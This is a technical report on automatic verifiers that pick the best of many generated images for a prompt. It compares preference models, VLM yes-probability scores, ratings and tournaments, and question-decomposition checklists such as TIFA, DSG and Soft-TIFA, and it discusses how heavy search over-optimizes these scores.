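# Vision-language judges and question checklists as verifiers for generated images under heavy search

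## Background: choosing among many generated images with an automatic scorer

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, and some are much better than others. Given the prompt "two apples on a plate", a generator may draw two apples on one run and three on the next. A simple way to get better pictures without retraining the generator is to run it many times and keep the best result. A person can choose among four candidates, but when there are hundreds per prompt, an automatic scorer, called a verifier, makes the choice. The quality of the final picture then depends on how well the verifier ranks the candidates.

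Older verifiers are models trained on human choices between images, and they give each image a single score. Newer ones ask questions of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. All of these verifiers make mistakes, and a long search has many chances to find an image that scores too high because of one.

### From noise to picture

During training, a diffusion model sees pictures with varying amounts of noise added and learns to estimate the clean picture underneath. To generate, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, with the prompt as a guide. In flow matching, a common version of the method, one step has a short formula, given here as in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026):

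$$z_{i+1} = z_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(z_i;\, t_i,\, c)$$

Here $z_i$ is the noisy image after $i$ steps, $c$ is the prompt in numerical form, and $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean picture). The network $v_\theta$ gives a direction along the line between the current image and the average of all clean images consistent with it. Each step moves the image a short way towards that average. As the noise falls, the average sharpens from a blur into a single picture.

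The network contains no randomness, so the same noise, prompt and settings give the same picture, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some samplers also add fresh noise during sampling, and the picture then depends on that noise too. An integer called the seed fixes the random draws. According to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), the seed affects the picture mostly through the starting noise and much less through the noise added later.

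Some starting noises produce better images than others, partly because of layout. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, found that a seed, which sets the starting noise, tends to place objects in the same areas of the image across many different prompts. On prompts for two objects of one kind, seed 50 left the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, room to place them side by side, and 14 of 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into small areas, and only 3 were correct. In a larger test, five seeds each produced 480 images for prompts that asked for four objects. The best seed was right 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On object categories outside that test, the highest and lowest accuracies were 38.3% and 17.5%. A VLM counted the objects in these larger tests, so the percentages include its miscounts,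 but differences this large between seeds are unlikely to come from chance alone.

Adding denoising steps uses more computation, but Ma and colleagues note that the gains flatten after a few dozen steps. Beyond that point, using extra computation to search for a better starting noise helps more than adding steps.

### Best-of-N and guided search

The plainest search is best-of-N, which works as follows for one prompt:

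1. Draw N starting noises at random.
2. Run the generator on each of them, with the same prompt and settings.
3. Give each finished image to the verifier, which returns a score.
4. Keep the image with the highest score and discard the rest.

In symbols, if $V(y, c)$ is the verifier's score for image $y$ and prompt $c$, the search returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} V(y, c).$$

Best-of-N takes about N times the computation of generating a single image, but the gain can be large. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) cites SANA 1.5, a generator whose GenEval score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 with N = 2,048 and a VLM as verifier. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colors and positions. Best-of-N can still fail if none of the N images is good, or if the verifier ranks a good image below a worse one. A larger N makes the first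 failure less likely but doesn't make the verifier rank images more accurately.

Ma and colleagues also tested two search methods that use the verifier's scores as they run. Zero-order search starts from one random noise, called the pivot. It draws a few noises at a fixed small distance from the pivot and generates an image from each. The noise that produced the best-scoring image becomes the new pivot. Repeating this many times leads towards higher scores without computing gradients.

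Search over paths happens during denoising. It partly denoises several noise samples, then makes several versions of each by adding different fresh noise. It denoises every version to slightly past the point where the noise was added, scores them, and keeps the best ones. It repeats this cycle until the images are clean, then uses best-of-N to select one of those remaining. Because verifiers are designed for clean images, the search scores the model's one-step prediction of each finished image.

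Zero-order search and search over paths both stay close to their starting points, which slows them down. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, Ma and colleagues searched for high scores from the preference model ImageReward with the generator FLUX.1-dev. Best-of-N raised the average score from 0.97 to 1.58, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths at the same number of generator calls. That count leaves out the time the verifier needs. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured total running time, with up to 300 seconds per prompt, and found a larger lead for best-of-N. With FLUX.1-dev on the benchmark GenAI-Bench, best-of-N's score averaged over the time budget was 0.60, compared with 0.57 for zero-order search and 0.51 and 0.44 for two searches that branch during denoising. The guided searches produced fewer candidates because they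 called the verifier frequently, and the candidates from branching often ended up nearly identical.

The simplest method is therefore a strong optimizer. Search pressure is how strongly a search optimizes the verifier's score. Generating more candidates, using gradients, and training against the score all increase it.

### Why the verifier must not mark its own work

The verifier chooses the image, and an evaluator, a separate model or a person, checks it afterwards. Bhatnagar calls the verifier the picker and the evaluator the judge, and does not let any verifier that could be used in practice serve as the evaluator. In this report, "VLM judge" means any VLM that scores images, compares them, or answers questions about them, in either role.

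If the same model selects and evaluates the images, the evaluation repeats the mistakes of the selection. Rawal and colleagues give an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". Several verifiers each selected an image, and ImageReward then scored all the selections. The image that ImageReward had selected contained a banana but received by far the highest score.

The same study shows how much such a check can overstate the benefit of search. When one model both selected and evaluated the images, search raised the measured score by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for the newer preference model HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which asks a VLM one question. These percentages can't be used to rank the three models by weakness, because ImageReward's average was low before the search, which makes even a modest rise a large percentage. Rawal and colleagues still suspect over-optimization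 in ImageReward's case, because its scores rose sharply with even a small pool of candidates and then stayed flat.

Two different models may also miss the same errors, especially when they are the same type of model. Human evaluators are a safer check, but they are slow and expensive, and much of the published evidence comes from automatic evaluators.

### Three families of verifier

A scalar preference model outputs one number per image, and its training data are human choices. Annotators see two images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

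$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(y_1, c) - r(y_2, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that people prefer the first image. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring image, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss

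$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w, c) - r(y_l, c)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all pairs of a preferred image $y_w$ and a rejected image $y_l$. Only differences enter the formula. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the loss marks a point above which an image counts as correct.

The main models of this family differ in whose choices they were trained on. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators, who ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users, which gave 136,892 pairs. For PickScore, *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web application where users generated images for their own prompts and clicked on the better of two. The training set held 583,747 such examples, with ties counted as half a win for each side. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025)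 has the largest set, 1.17 million comparisons, drawn from panels of 9 to 19 annotators per pair and from the recorded choices of Midjourney users. Its data also include real photographs as examples of high quality. HPSv3 is built on a VLM, but it belongs with the scalar models because it computes its score from the VLM's internal features rather than from answers to questions.

Such a score mixes several qualities. The annotators for HPSv3 weighed beauty, match with the prompt and overall coherence, and a single choice does not show which of these decided it. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that, compared with a general image-text matcher, their PickScore model often favored the more attractive image, sometimes with a loss of faithfulness, meaning how fully and correctly an image shows what its prompt asks for. The choices are also noisy. PickScore predicted users' choices in 70.5% of test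 cases, while human experts, who did not know what the users had in mind, predicted 68.0%.

The second family uses one question to a VLM about the whole prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduces VQAScore, in which the VLM is asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The score is the probability the VLM assigns to the answer "Yes". Other single-question judges have the VLM grade the image. An off-the-shelf VLM can do either task without training on human preferences between images.

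Question-decomposition verifiers, the third family, split the prompt into small visual questions, have a VLM answer each and combine the answers into a score. For the plate above, the questions might be whether there is a plate, how many apples there are, and whether a banana is present. *EPIC* (2026) gives the main argument for this design, which is that it is hard to tell from one overall score which requirements of a prompt an image has missed. A checklist would record the banana under its own question, but it does not check anything the prompt leaves unsaid, such as the number of fingers on a hand.

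### How verifier hacking got its name

The term comes from an experiment that used class labels instead of prompts. Ma and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to produce images for labels such as "Siberian husky". Their random search, another name for best-of-N, tried up to 256 starting noises per image. The verifier was an image classifier built on either CLIP or DINO, two vision models, and the search kept the image with the highest score for the requested class.

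As the search grew, the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier recognizes with confidence, kept rising. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the whole set of generated images with real ones and is better when lower, began to worsen past a certain point. The scores diverged because the husky images were becoming more realistic but less varied. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, rose, while recall, the share of real variety that the generated set covers, fell.

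Ma and colleagues attributed this to the verifier scoring one image at a time. A classifier gives the most typical husky the highest score every time, without regard to variety. Best-of-N made matters worse because it can draw from the entire space of noises and converges quickly on whatever the verifier scores highly. The two local searches reduced the loss of variety, although zero-order search also suffered from it when its steps were large. When images were selected by FID itself, FID improved substantially with more search, which showed that good and varied images were available but that selecting by classifier score had led the search away from them. Ma and colleagues compared the effect to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and named it verifier hacking.

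A user who wants one picture of a husky loses little from this kind of collapse. The term now also covers a wider problem, in which search raises the verifier's score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The same study includes a mild case with text prompts. On DrawBench, with about 96 images per prompt, selecting for a predictor of visual beauty raised the beauty score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, a measure of match with the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIPScore instead raised it to 0.82 and lowered the beauty score to 5.68. A VLM evaluator still rated both selections above the unsearched images, so the damage was limited at this budget.

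ImageReward did better. Selecting for it improved every measure in that test, and it beat the other verifiers in all six categories of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for colors, shapes, counts and positions. These results don't contradict the example of the banana on the plate, because an average over hundreds of prompts can rise even when the verifier picks a plainly wrong image for some of them. The averages also came from automatic evaluators, and a longer search might have given worse results.

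For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives mathematical conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score too hard inevitably lowers true quality. The analysis covers best-of-N, among other methods. If image verifiers meet similar conditions, all three families are vulnerable and can differ only in how much search they withstand. People want an image that is faithful to the prompt and globally coherent, meaning that it forms a plausible whole with intact objects and anatomy. The question is which family's score keeps tracking both qualities as the search grows.

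## How a vision-language model gives an image one score

A search needs a number for each image, but a VLM produces text. Three methods are commonly used to get a score from a VLM: read the probability it gives to the answer "Yes", ask it for a rating, or show it two images at a time and build a ranking from its choices. The same VLM can be used for all three. The methods differ in how much computation they need and how finely they separate the best candidates. Fine separation matters more as the pool of candidates grows, because a large pool usually holds many images that look about right.

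### The probability of "Yes"

A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A user normally sees only the token that comes out, but VQAScore reads the probabilities. Its input is the image and a question built from the whole prompt: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." In symbols, the score is

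$$\text{VQAScore}(y, c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid y,\, q(c))$$

Here $y$ is the image, $c$ the prompt and $q(c)$ the question. If "Yes" and "No" share nearly all of the probability, the score depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$\text{VQAScore}(y, c) \approx \sigma(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In an example with invented logits for the prompt "two apples on a plate", an image with three apples has a gap of −2 and scores 0.12. A blurred image with two apples has a gap of 2 and scores 0.88. Two clear images with two apples have gaps of 6 and 8 and score 0.9975 and 0.9997. The search keeps the last one. The score saturates, meaning that it flattens near 0 and 1, so raising the gap from −2 to 2 adds 0.76 to the score, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds only 0.002.

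Keeping every image for which the VLM answers "Yes" would be simpler than using the probability, but it can let through most of the wrong images. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* reports that, on a set of difficult image-caption pairs, the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". The probability can still rank images despite such a bias, because a bias that adds the same amount to every gap leaves the order unchanged.

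The same paper introduces CLIP-FlanT5, a VLM trained for this purpose, in which the question influences how the image is encoded. In many open VLMs, such as LLaVA-1.5, the image comes first, so its encoding can't depend on the question. The paper compares the two models on Winoground, where each item has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP-FlanT5 matched both captions to the right photograph for 57.5% of items, compared with 41.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 88.5% for people and 25% for guessing.

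CLIP-FlanT5 is now dated. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that CLIP-FlanT5 separates generators less clearly than GPT-4o does, though their trends are similar. But the same question can be used with any VLM that exposes its token probabilities, and Bhatnagar used it with the newer 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5.

VQAScore is fast because the VLM processes the image and question only once and doesn't write any text. Bhatnagar measured 0.04 seconds per image for scoring and 1.75 seconds for generating. Scoring takes a larger share of the time when the generator is very fast. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) used SANA-Sprint, which makes an image in a single step. With a standard VLM verifier, one candidate took 277 milliseconds from noise to score. A verifier that uses the generator's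 internal features, before the image is finished, cut this to 102 milliseconds.

### What saturation does to the ranking

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, compared six automatic scores on about 357,000 images, roughly 100 for each of 3,500 difficult prompts. One was a version of VQAScore that averages the probability of "yes" over several wordings of the question. Its scores clustered near 0 and near 1, while the other five, including ImageReward and PickScore, each formed a single narrow peak. Chen and colleagues concluded that only the VQAScore version separated successes from failures, and chose it as the training reward.

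The shape of the score distribution is weaker evidence of how well a judge will work for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A narrow peak does no harm if better images still score higher. Scores that pile up near 1 separate good images from bad ones clearly but leave only tiny differences among the good ones, and those differences decide which image wins.

Bucciarelli and colleagues found that such tiny differences help to rank images that all get a "yes". Their scale ran from −1 for a certain "no" to 1 for a certain "yes", and about 80% of the standard verifier's scores lay within 0.05 of one end. Each method had 1.1 seconds per prompt, enough for about four candidates with the standard verifier. Choosing at random among the images with the answer "yes" gave an accuracy of 75.3% on GenEval, and choosing the one with the highest probability gave 78.8%. With a faster verifier,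 which gave less extreme scores and had time for about nine candidates, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.5%. A person might see smaller gains, because both verifiers learned from labels produced by GenEval's own checker.

Gains shrink as the search gets longer. In Bhatnagar's study, an image counted as correct if two automatic evaluators both passed it. A single image from the base generator was correct for 41.2% of prompts. Best-of-16 with the VQAScore question raised this to 58.8%, and best-of-32 only to 60.3%. Yet 75.6% of prompts had a correct image among the first 16, so the verifier often ranked an incorrect image above a correct one. These figures don't show how much of this gap came from saturation and how much from the VLM misreading the image.

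Like a checklist, the question covers only what the prompt mentions, so an image of two apples on a plate can score close to 1 even if the table under the plate has five legs. The original paper also lists aesthetics among the qualities VQAScore does not evaluate.

### A rating from 0 to 10

A VLM can also grade an image directly. This method needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. Rawal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, the prompt, one image and a scale from 0 to 10. A 9 or 10 meant that every element was present and correct, and a 5 or 6 meant that the core idea was there but had significant gaps. They told the VLM to consider objects, scene, colors, style and composition, and to ignore minor flaws in visual quality. The VLM then wrote one or two sentences of reasoning, a yes or no, and the score. Like VQAScore, this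 takes one call per image, but the call is longer because the VLM writes out its answer.

A scale with 11 values is too coarse for a large pool. Among 100 images, at least ten must share a rating, and the good ones cluster in the top few values. Rawal and colleagues found that over 80% of prompts had more than one candidate with the top score, and about 30% had 20 or more. If one of 20 tied images is the best, a random choice finds it 5% of the time, so the last and most important step of the search was close to random. The candidates were unfinished drafts that took little compute to generate, which may have made ties more common than among finished images.

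One remedy is to combine the rating with the idea behind VQAScore. *Undertone* (2026), a study of VLMs as judges of beauty, starts the answer for the model so that the next token must be the rating. It then reads the probability $p(r)$ of each rating $r$ from 1 to 10 and takes the expected value:

$$s = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r\, p(r)$$

Suppose the VLM gives one image a 7 with probability 0.1, an 8 with 0.6 and a 9 with 0.3. For another image the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the expected values are 8.2 and 7.8. Computing an expected value again requires token probabilities, and the finer score isn't necessarily more accurate.

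Ratings also vary from run to run when the VLM samples its answers at random. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran one VLM judge five times on the same images and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On one set of human preferences, alpha was 0.73 for choices derived from ratings and 0.86 when the judge compared the images directly. In a large pool, a few images will get a high rating just because of this variation, and best-of-N will favor them.

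### Comparing two images

In a pairwise comparison, the VLM receives the prompt and two images and picks the better one. Rawal and colleagues also asked the VLM for a confidence level and allowed a tie only if the images were indistinguishable. A comparison avoids the coarse scale because the judge doesn't have to choose between an 8 and a 9 for an image.

Vision-language models also agree with people more often when they compare two images than when they rate each one separately. In the GenArena study, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters matched human choices between generated images in 49.1% of cases with separate ratings and 60.5% with comparisons. InternVL3.5 rose from 50.7% to 61.9%. Both models still disagreed with people in about two cases out of five when comparing images. Ties may explain part of the improvement, since two equal ratings can't match a person's choice of one image.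 A version of Qwen3-VL trained to evaluate images gained less, from 64.2% to 67.0%.

When a vision-language model compares two images, its answer can depend on which image comes first. *Maestro* (2025) repeatedly revises a prompt and compares each new image with the best one so far. To reduce this effect, it queries the model equally often in both orders for every pair and breaks ties at random. Using both orders at least doubles the number of calls.

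The larger problem is the number of pairs. Comparing every pair among $M$ images takes $M(M-1)/2$ calls, which is 120 for 16 images, 2,016 for 64 and 499,500 for 1,000. A search with a fixed time limit has to generate fewer candidates to leave time for these calls. Comparisons also have no standard of correctness, so one image still wins even if all 64 wrongly show three apples.

### Rating first, then a tournament

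Flash-BoN, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, generates many cheap drafts, selects one and finishes only that one at full quality. To select it, the method uses ratings to discard the weaker drafts and comparisons to rank the rest. It keeps track of the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each comparison, an image's Elo rating $R$ changes by the difference between the actual result $S$ and the expected result $E$, as *VLEU* (2024) sets out:

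$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K (S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{old}})/400}}$$

$S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. $K$, often 32, sets the size of the change. The formula for $E$ is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where 174 Elo points equal one point of preference score.

With the default settings and 64 drafts, the selection works as follows:

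1. The VLM rates all 64 drafts. A draft with rating $s$ starts with $1500 + 100(s - 5)$ Elo points, so a 9 starts at 1,900 and an 8 at 1,800. The top 32 stay.
2. The method sorts these 32 by Elo and makes 48 comparisons between neighbors, where the order is least certain. A confident answer changes the Elo ratings more than a hesitant one. The top 16 stay.
3. Every remaining draft meets every other, which takes 120 comparisons. The draft with the highest Elo rating wins.

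The starting points give the first ratings a lasting influence. Suppose a draft rated 8 beats a draft rated 9 that started 100 points ahead. The lower-rated draft's expected result was 0.36, so with $K = 32$ it gains about 20.5 points and its opponent loses as many. This narrows the gap by 41 points, but the draft rated 9 stays ahead. Comparisons have the most effect between drafts with equal ratings, because these start level and a single comparison is enough to separate them.

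Elo ratings updated after every comparison also depend on the order of the comparisons, as *WildVision* (2024) notes. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this.

The procedure takes 64 ratings and 168 comparisons, or 232 calls. Rawal and colleagues put the number of calls per draft at about 1.5, but their formulas give 3.6 for a pool of this size, and that number rises as the pool grows. The number of comparisons in the final tournament still grows with the square of the pool's size, although it is only about a sixteenth of what a full ranking would need.

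They also tried other ways of choosing a winner, on 100 prompts from GenAI-Bench. The call counts below are for a pool of 64.

| Method | Calls | Result under a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 2,016 comparisons | Worse than ratings alone at short limits, catches up at long ones |
| Knockout | 63 comparisons | Weak throughout |
| Swiss tournament (opponents with similar records) | 192 comparisons | Behind the two mixed methods |
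| Rate all, then compare every pair in the top three | 64 ratings, 3 comparisons | Among the best |
| Flash-BoN's three stages | 64 ratings, 168 comparisons | Among the best |

The knockout takes little compute, but one wrong answer can eliminate the best image. The top-three method's success shows that a few comparisons can be enough if they all go to the leading candidates. When Rawal and colleagues instead ran their three stages with only about one comparison per surviving draft, the results were hardly better than with ratings alone. Under a time limit, VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose better images than one with 3 billion or one with 72 billion. The 3-billion model judged poorly, and the 72-billion model was so slow that the search produced fewer candidates.

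The gain from the comparisons was real but small. Rawal and colleagues measured it with VQAScore as the evaluator, averaged over time limits of up to 300 seconds and over the four images that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Wan2.1 1.3B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N with full-quality images | 0.645 | 0.594 |
| Cheap drafts, ratings only | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| Cheap drafts, ratings and comparisons | 0.666 | 0.680 |

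For the small generator Wan2.1, the comparisons accounted for two thirds of the improvement over plain best-of-N. For FLUX.1-dev, most of the improvement came from having more drafts to choose from. At a limit of 90 seconds, the comparisons barely changed the score, which went from 0.729 to 0.731 for Wan2.1 and from 0.757 to 0.754 for FLUX.1-dev. They helped at longer limits, when the pool of drafts was larger. Both the verifier and the evaluator were VLMs, so they may share errors.

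### Ties also limit the search

Ties waste good candidates, but they also limit how far a search can push the score. Suppose that 10% of a generator's images for some prompt get the top rating, and that 80% of those are correct. With 16 images, the chance that at least one has the top rating is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. With 64 images it is 99.9%. If the search breaks ties at random, its choice is then correct about 80% of the time, whether the pool holds 64 images or 6,000. Accuracy levels off at the share of top-rated images that are correct.

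A finer score breaks the ties in the top group, so accuracy is no longer fixed at 80%. If the correct images in that group tend to score higher than the wrong ones, accuracy rises above 80%. Bucciarelli and colleagues saw such a gain when they picked the image with the highest probability instead of choosing at random, though they had only about four to nine candidates. If the highest scores go to images with mistakes the VLM fails to detect, accuracy falls below 80% and can keep falling as the pool grows.

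The tournament in Flash-BoN gives a finer score in this sense. It keeps selecting for the VLM's preferences after the ratings can no longer separate the images, so it puts more search pressure on the VLM with the same pool of candidates. It can correct a rating that was too high by chance, because the VLM evaluates the image several more times. It is much less likely to correct a mistake that the VLM makes every time. If the VLM misses a third apple half hidden behind the others when it rates the image, it will probably miss it in the comparisons too.

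## How a prompt is split into visual questions

In a question-decomposition verifier, a language model turns the prompt into small visual questions, a VLM answers them for each image, and a fixed rule combines the answers into one score.

An image generated from the prompt "a green laptop left of a pink pizza" can get five things right or wrong: the laptop, the pizza, the color of each, and their relative positions. The language model writes its questions once, from the text alone, and the VLM goes through the same list for every candidate image in the search.

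### TIFA: two questions for each element

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first methods for splitting a prompt into visual questions. The language model GPT-3 is given fifteen worked examples. It then lists the elements of a new prompt, such as objects, colors, counts and positions, and writes two questions about each. For "green" these might be "Is the laptop green?", with the choices yes and no, and "What color is the laptop?", with the choices green, black, silver and red. Another language model answers every question from the text of the prompt, and TIFA drops the questions on which the two models disagree. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found seven unreasonable.

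The VLM answers the remaining questions about the image, and the score is the share it answers as the prompt implies:

$$\text{TIFA}(y, c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the answer that follows from the prompt $c$, and $\hat a_i$ is the VLM's answer for the image $y$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If eight of ten answers match, the image scores 0.8.

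Hu and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of 800 images. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. With the VLM that Hu and colleagues recommended, TIFA took 1.6 seconds per image, which they considered fast enough for choosing among candidates because diffusion models of the time took longer to generate an image.

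### DSG: one fact per question

If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle may be missing or it may have the wrong color. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, use this example to argue for atomic questions, which check one fact each. Their method, DSG, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired it. It builds the list in three steps, each with its own instructions to a language model:

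1. Break the prompt into tuples, which are short records of single facts. An object gives a tuple with one entry (laptop), an attribute gives one with two (laptop, green), and a relation gives one with three (left of, laptop, pizza).
2. Turn each tuple into a yes-or-no question.
3. Record which questions depend on which others. "Is the laptop green?" makes sense only if there is a laptop, so "Is there a laptop?" is its parent.

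Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of DSG's questions atomic and 97.5% unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's. TIFA's repetition is partly deliberate, because asking a question in a second wording protects against an accidental wrong answer. But Cho and colleagues object that the repeats give some parts of the prompt more weight than others. If three of a list's questions concern the laptop's color and one concerns its position, the color counts three times as much.

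DSG's better questions didn't help with every VLM. With PaLI, a large VLM from Google, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.57 for DSG and 0.43 for TIFA. With InstructBLIP, it was 0.44 for DSG and 0.46 for TIFA.

### When the object is missing

VLMs often give nonsensical answers about objects that aren't in the image. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a VLM answered "no" when asked whether there was a car and "yes" when asked whether the car was playing soccer. DSG therefore gives a question no points if any of its parents has failed:

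$$s_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = \text{yes}] \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} s_j, \qquad \text{DSG}(y, c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

$\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of question $i$. For a question without parents, the product is 1 and only the VLM's answer counts.

Suppose the generator has drawn a green book instead of a laptop, to the left of a pink pizza. The VLM notices that there is no laptop but then treats the book as one:

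| Question | Parents | VLM's answer | Points without the rule | Points with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a laptop? | none | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Is there a pizza? | none | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Is the laptop green? | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Is the pizza pink? | 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the laptop left of the pizza? | 1 and 2 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The rule can change which image a search selects. An image with a green laptop on the wrong side of the pizza fails only question 5, so it scores 0.8 with or without the rule. It ties with the image of the book without the rule but scores higher with it, and most people would probably agree that the laptop image is closer to the prompt. TIFA's formula has no such rule, although Hu and colleagues told their human raters to treat everything about a missing object as missing too.

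Cho and colleagues compared three ways to treat a question whose parent has failed, which were to score it zero, drop it from the average, or ignore the dependency. The image of the book would score 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8 under these methods. With PaLI, the results matched people's judgments on 73.8%, 71.4% and 65.2% of individual questions. Part of the advantage of scoring zero comes from the setup, because the annotators marked questions about absent objects as invalid. The correlation with ratings of whole images hardly changed, at 0.571, 0.561 and 0.570.

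Best-of-N depends on the ranking of whole images, so these results don't suggest that the rule improves the average choice by much. But the test had only one image per prompt from each of five generators. A search through hundreds of candidates has more chances to find an image that gets points for an object it doesn't contain.

### Soft-TIFA: probabilities instead of yes and no

With five yes-or-no questions, an image can get only six different scores, so a large pool will contain many ties. The remedy is the same as for single questions: use the probability of the answer. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, apply it to each question on the list and call the result Soft-TIFA. If $p_i$ is the probability that the VLM gives to the expected answer to question $i$, there are two ways to combine the probabilities:

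$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}} = \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \Big)^{1/n}$$

AM stands for the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, and GM for the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one probability is low. In an invented example, a sharp image has the laptop on the wrong side, so the VLM gives four questions 0.99 and the one about position 0.05. A blurred image has everything right, but the blur lowers the VLM's probability to 0.75 on all five questions. The sharp, wrong image scores higher on the arithmetic mean, 0.80 to 0.75, while the blurred, correct one scores higher on the geometric mean, 0.75 to 0.54.

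All candidates in a search have the same number of questions, so ranking them by the geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the product of the probabilities. One probability of 0.05 lowers the product about as much as 28 probabilities of 0.9, so many passes can't make up for a clear failure. But one confident mistake by the VLM can also eliminate a correct image.

Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2, their replacement for the original GenEval, on which recent generators score close to the maximum. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten atoms each, where an atom is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. Templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so every atom has a question. This works only for prompts made from a template, and a language model still has to write the questions for a user's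 own prompt.

Human annotators marked each atom as right or wrong, and an image counted as correct only if every atom was right. Kamath and colleagues then measured how well each score separated correct images from incorrect ones. The table gives this as AUROC, the percent chance that a random correct image scores higher than a random incorrect one, where guessing would give 50.

| VLM | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
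|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

Splitting the prompt helped with the open Qwen models, but the geometric mean's lead over a single question shrank from 6.0 points with the oldest model to 2.1 with the newest. With GPT-4o, the single question did better. Kamath and colleagues note that it is unclear what GPT-4o's reported probabilities represent, but that can't be the whole explanation, since TIFA uses only the answers and did worst of all with GPT-4o.

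The test also mixes images for short and long prompts, whereas best-of-N compares images for the same prompt. Generators get nearly all of the longest prompts wrong, so a score can do well partly by being low for long prompts, which doesn't help best-of-N choose an image.

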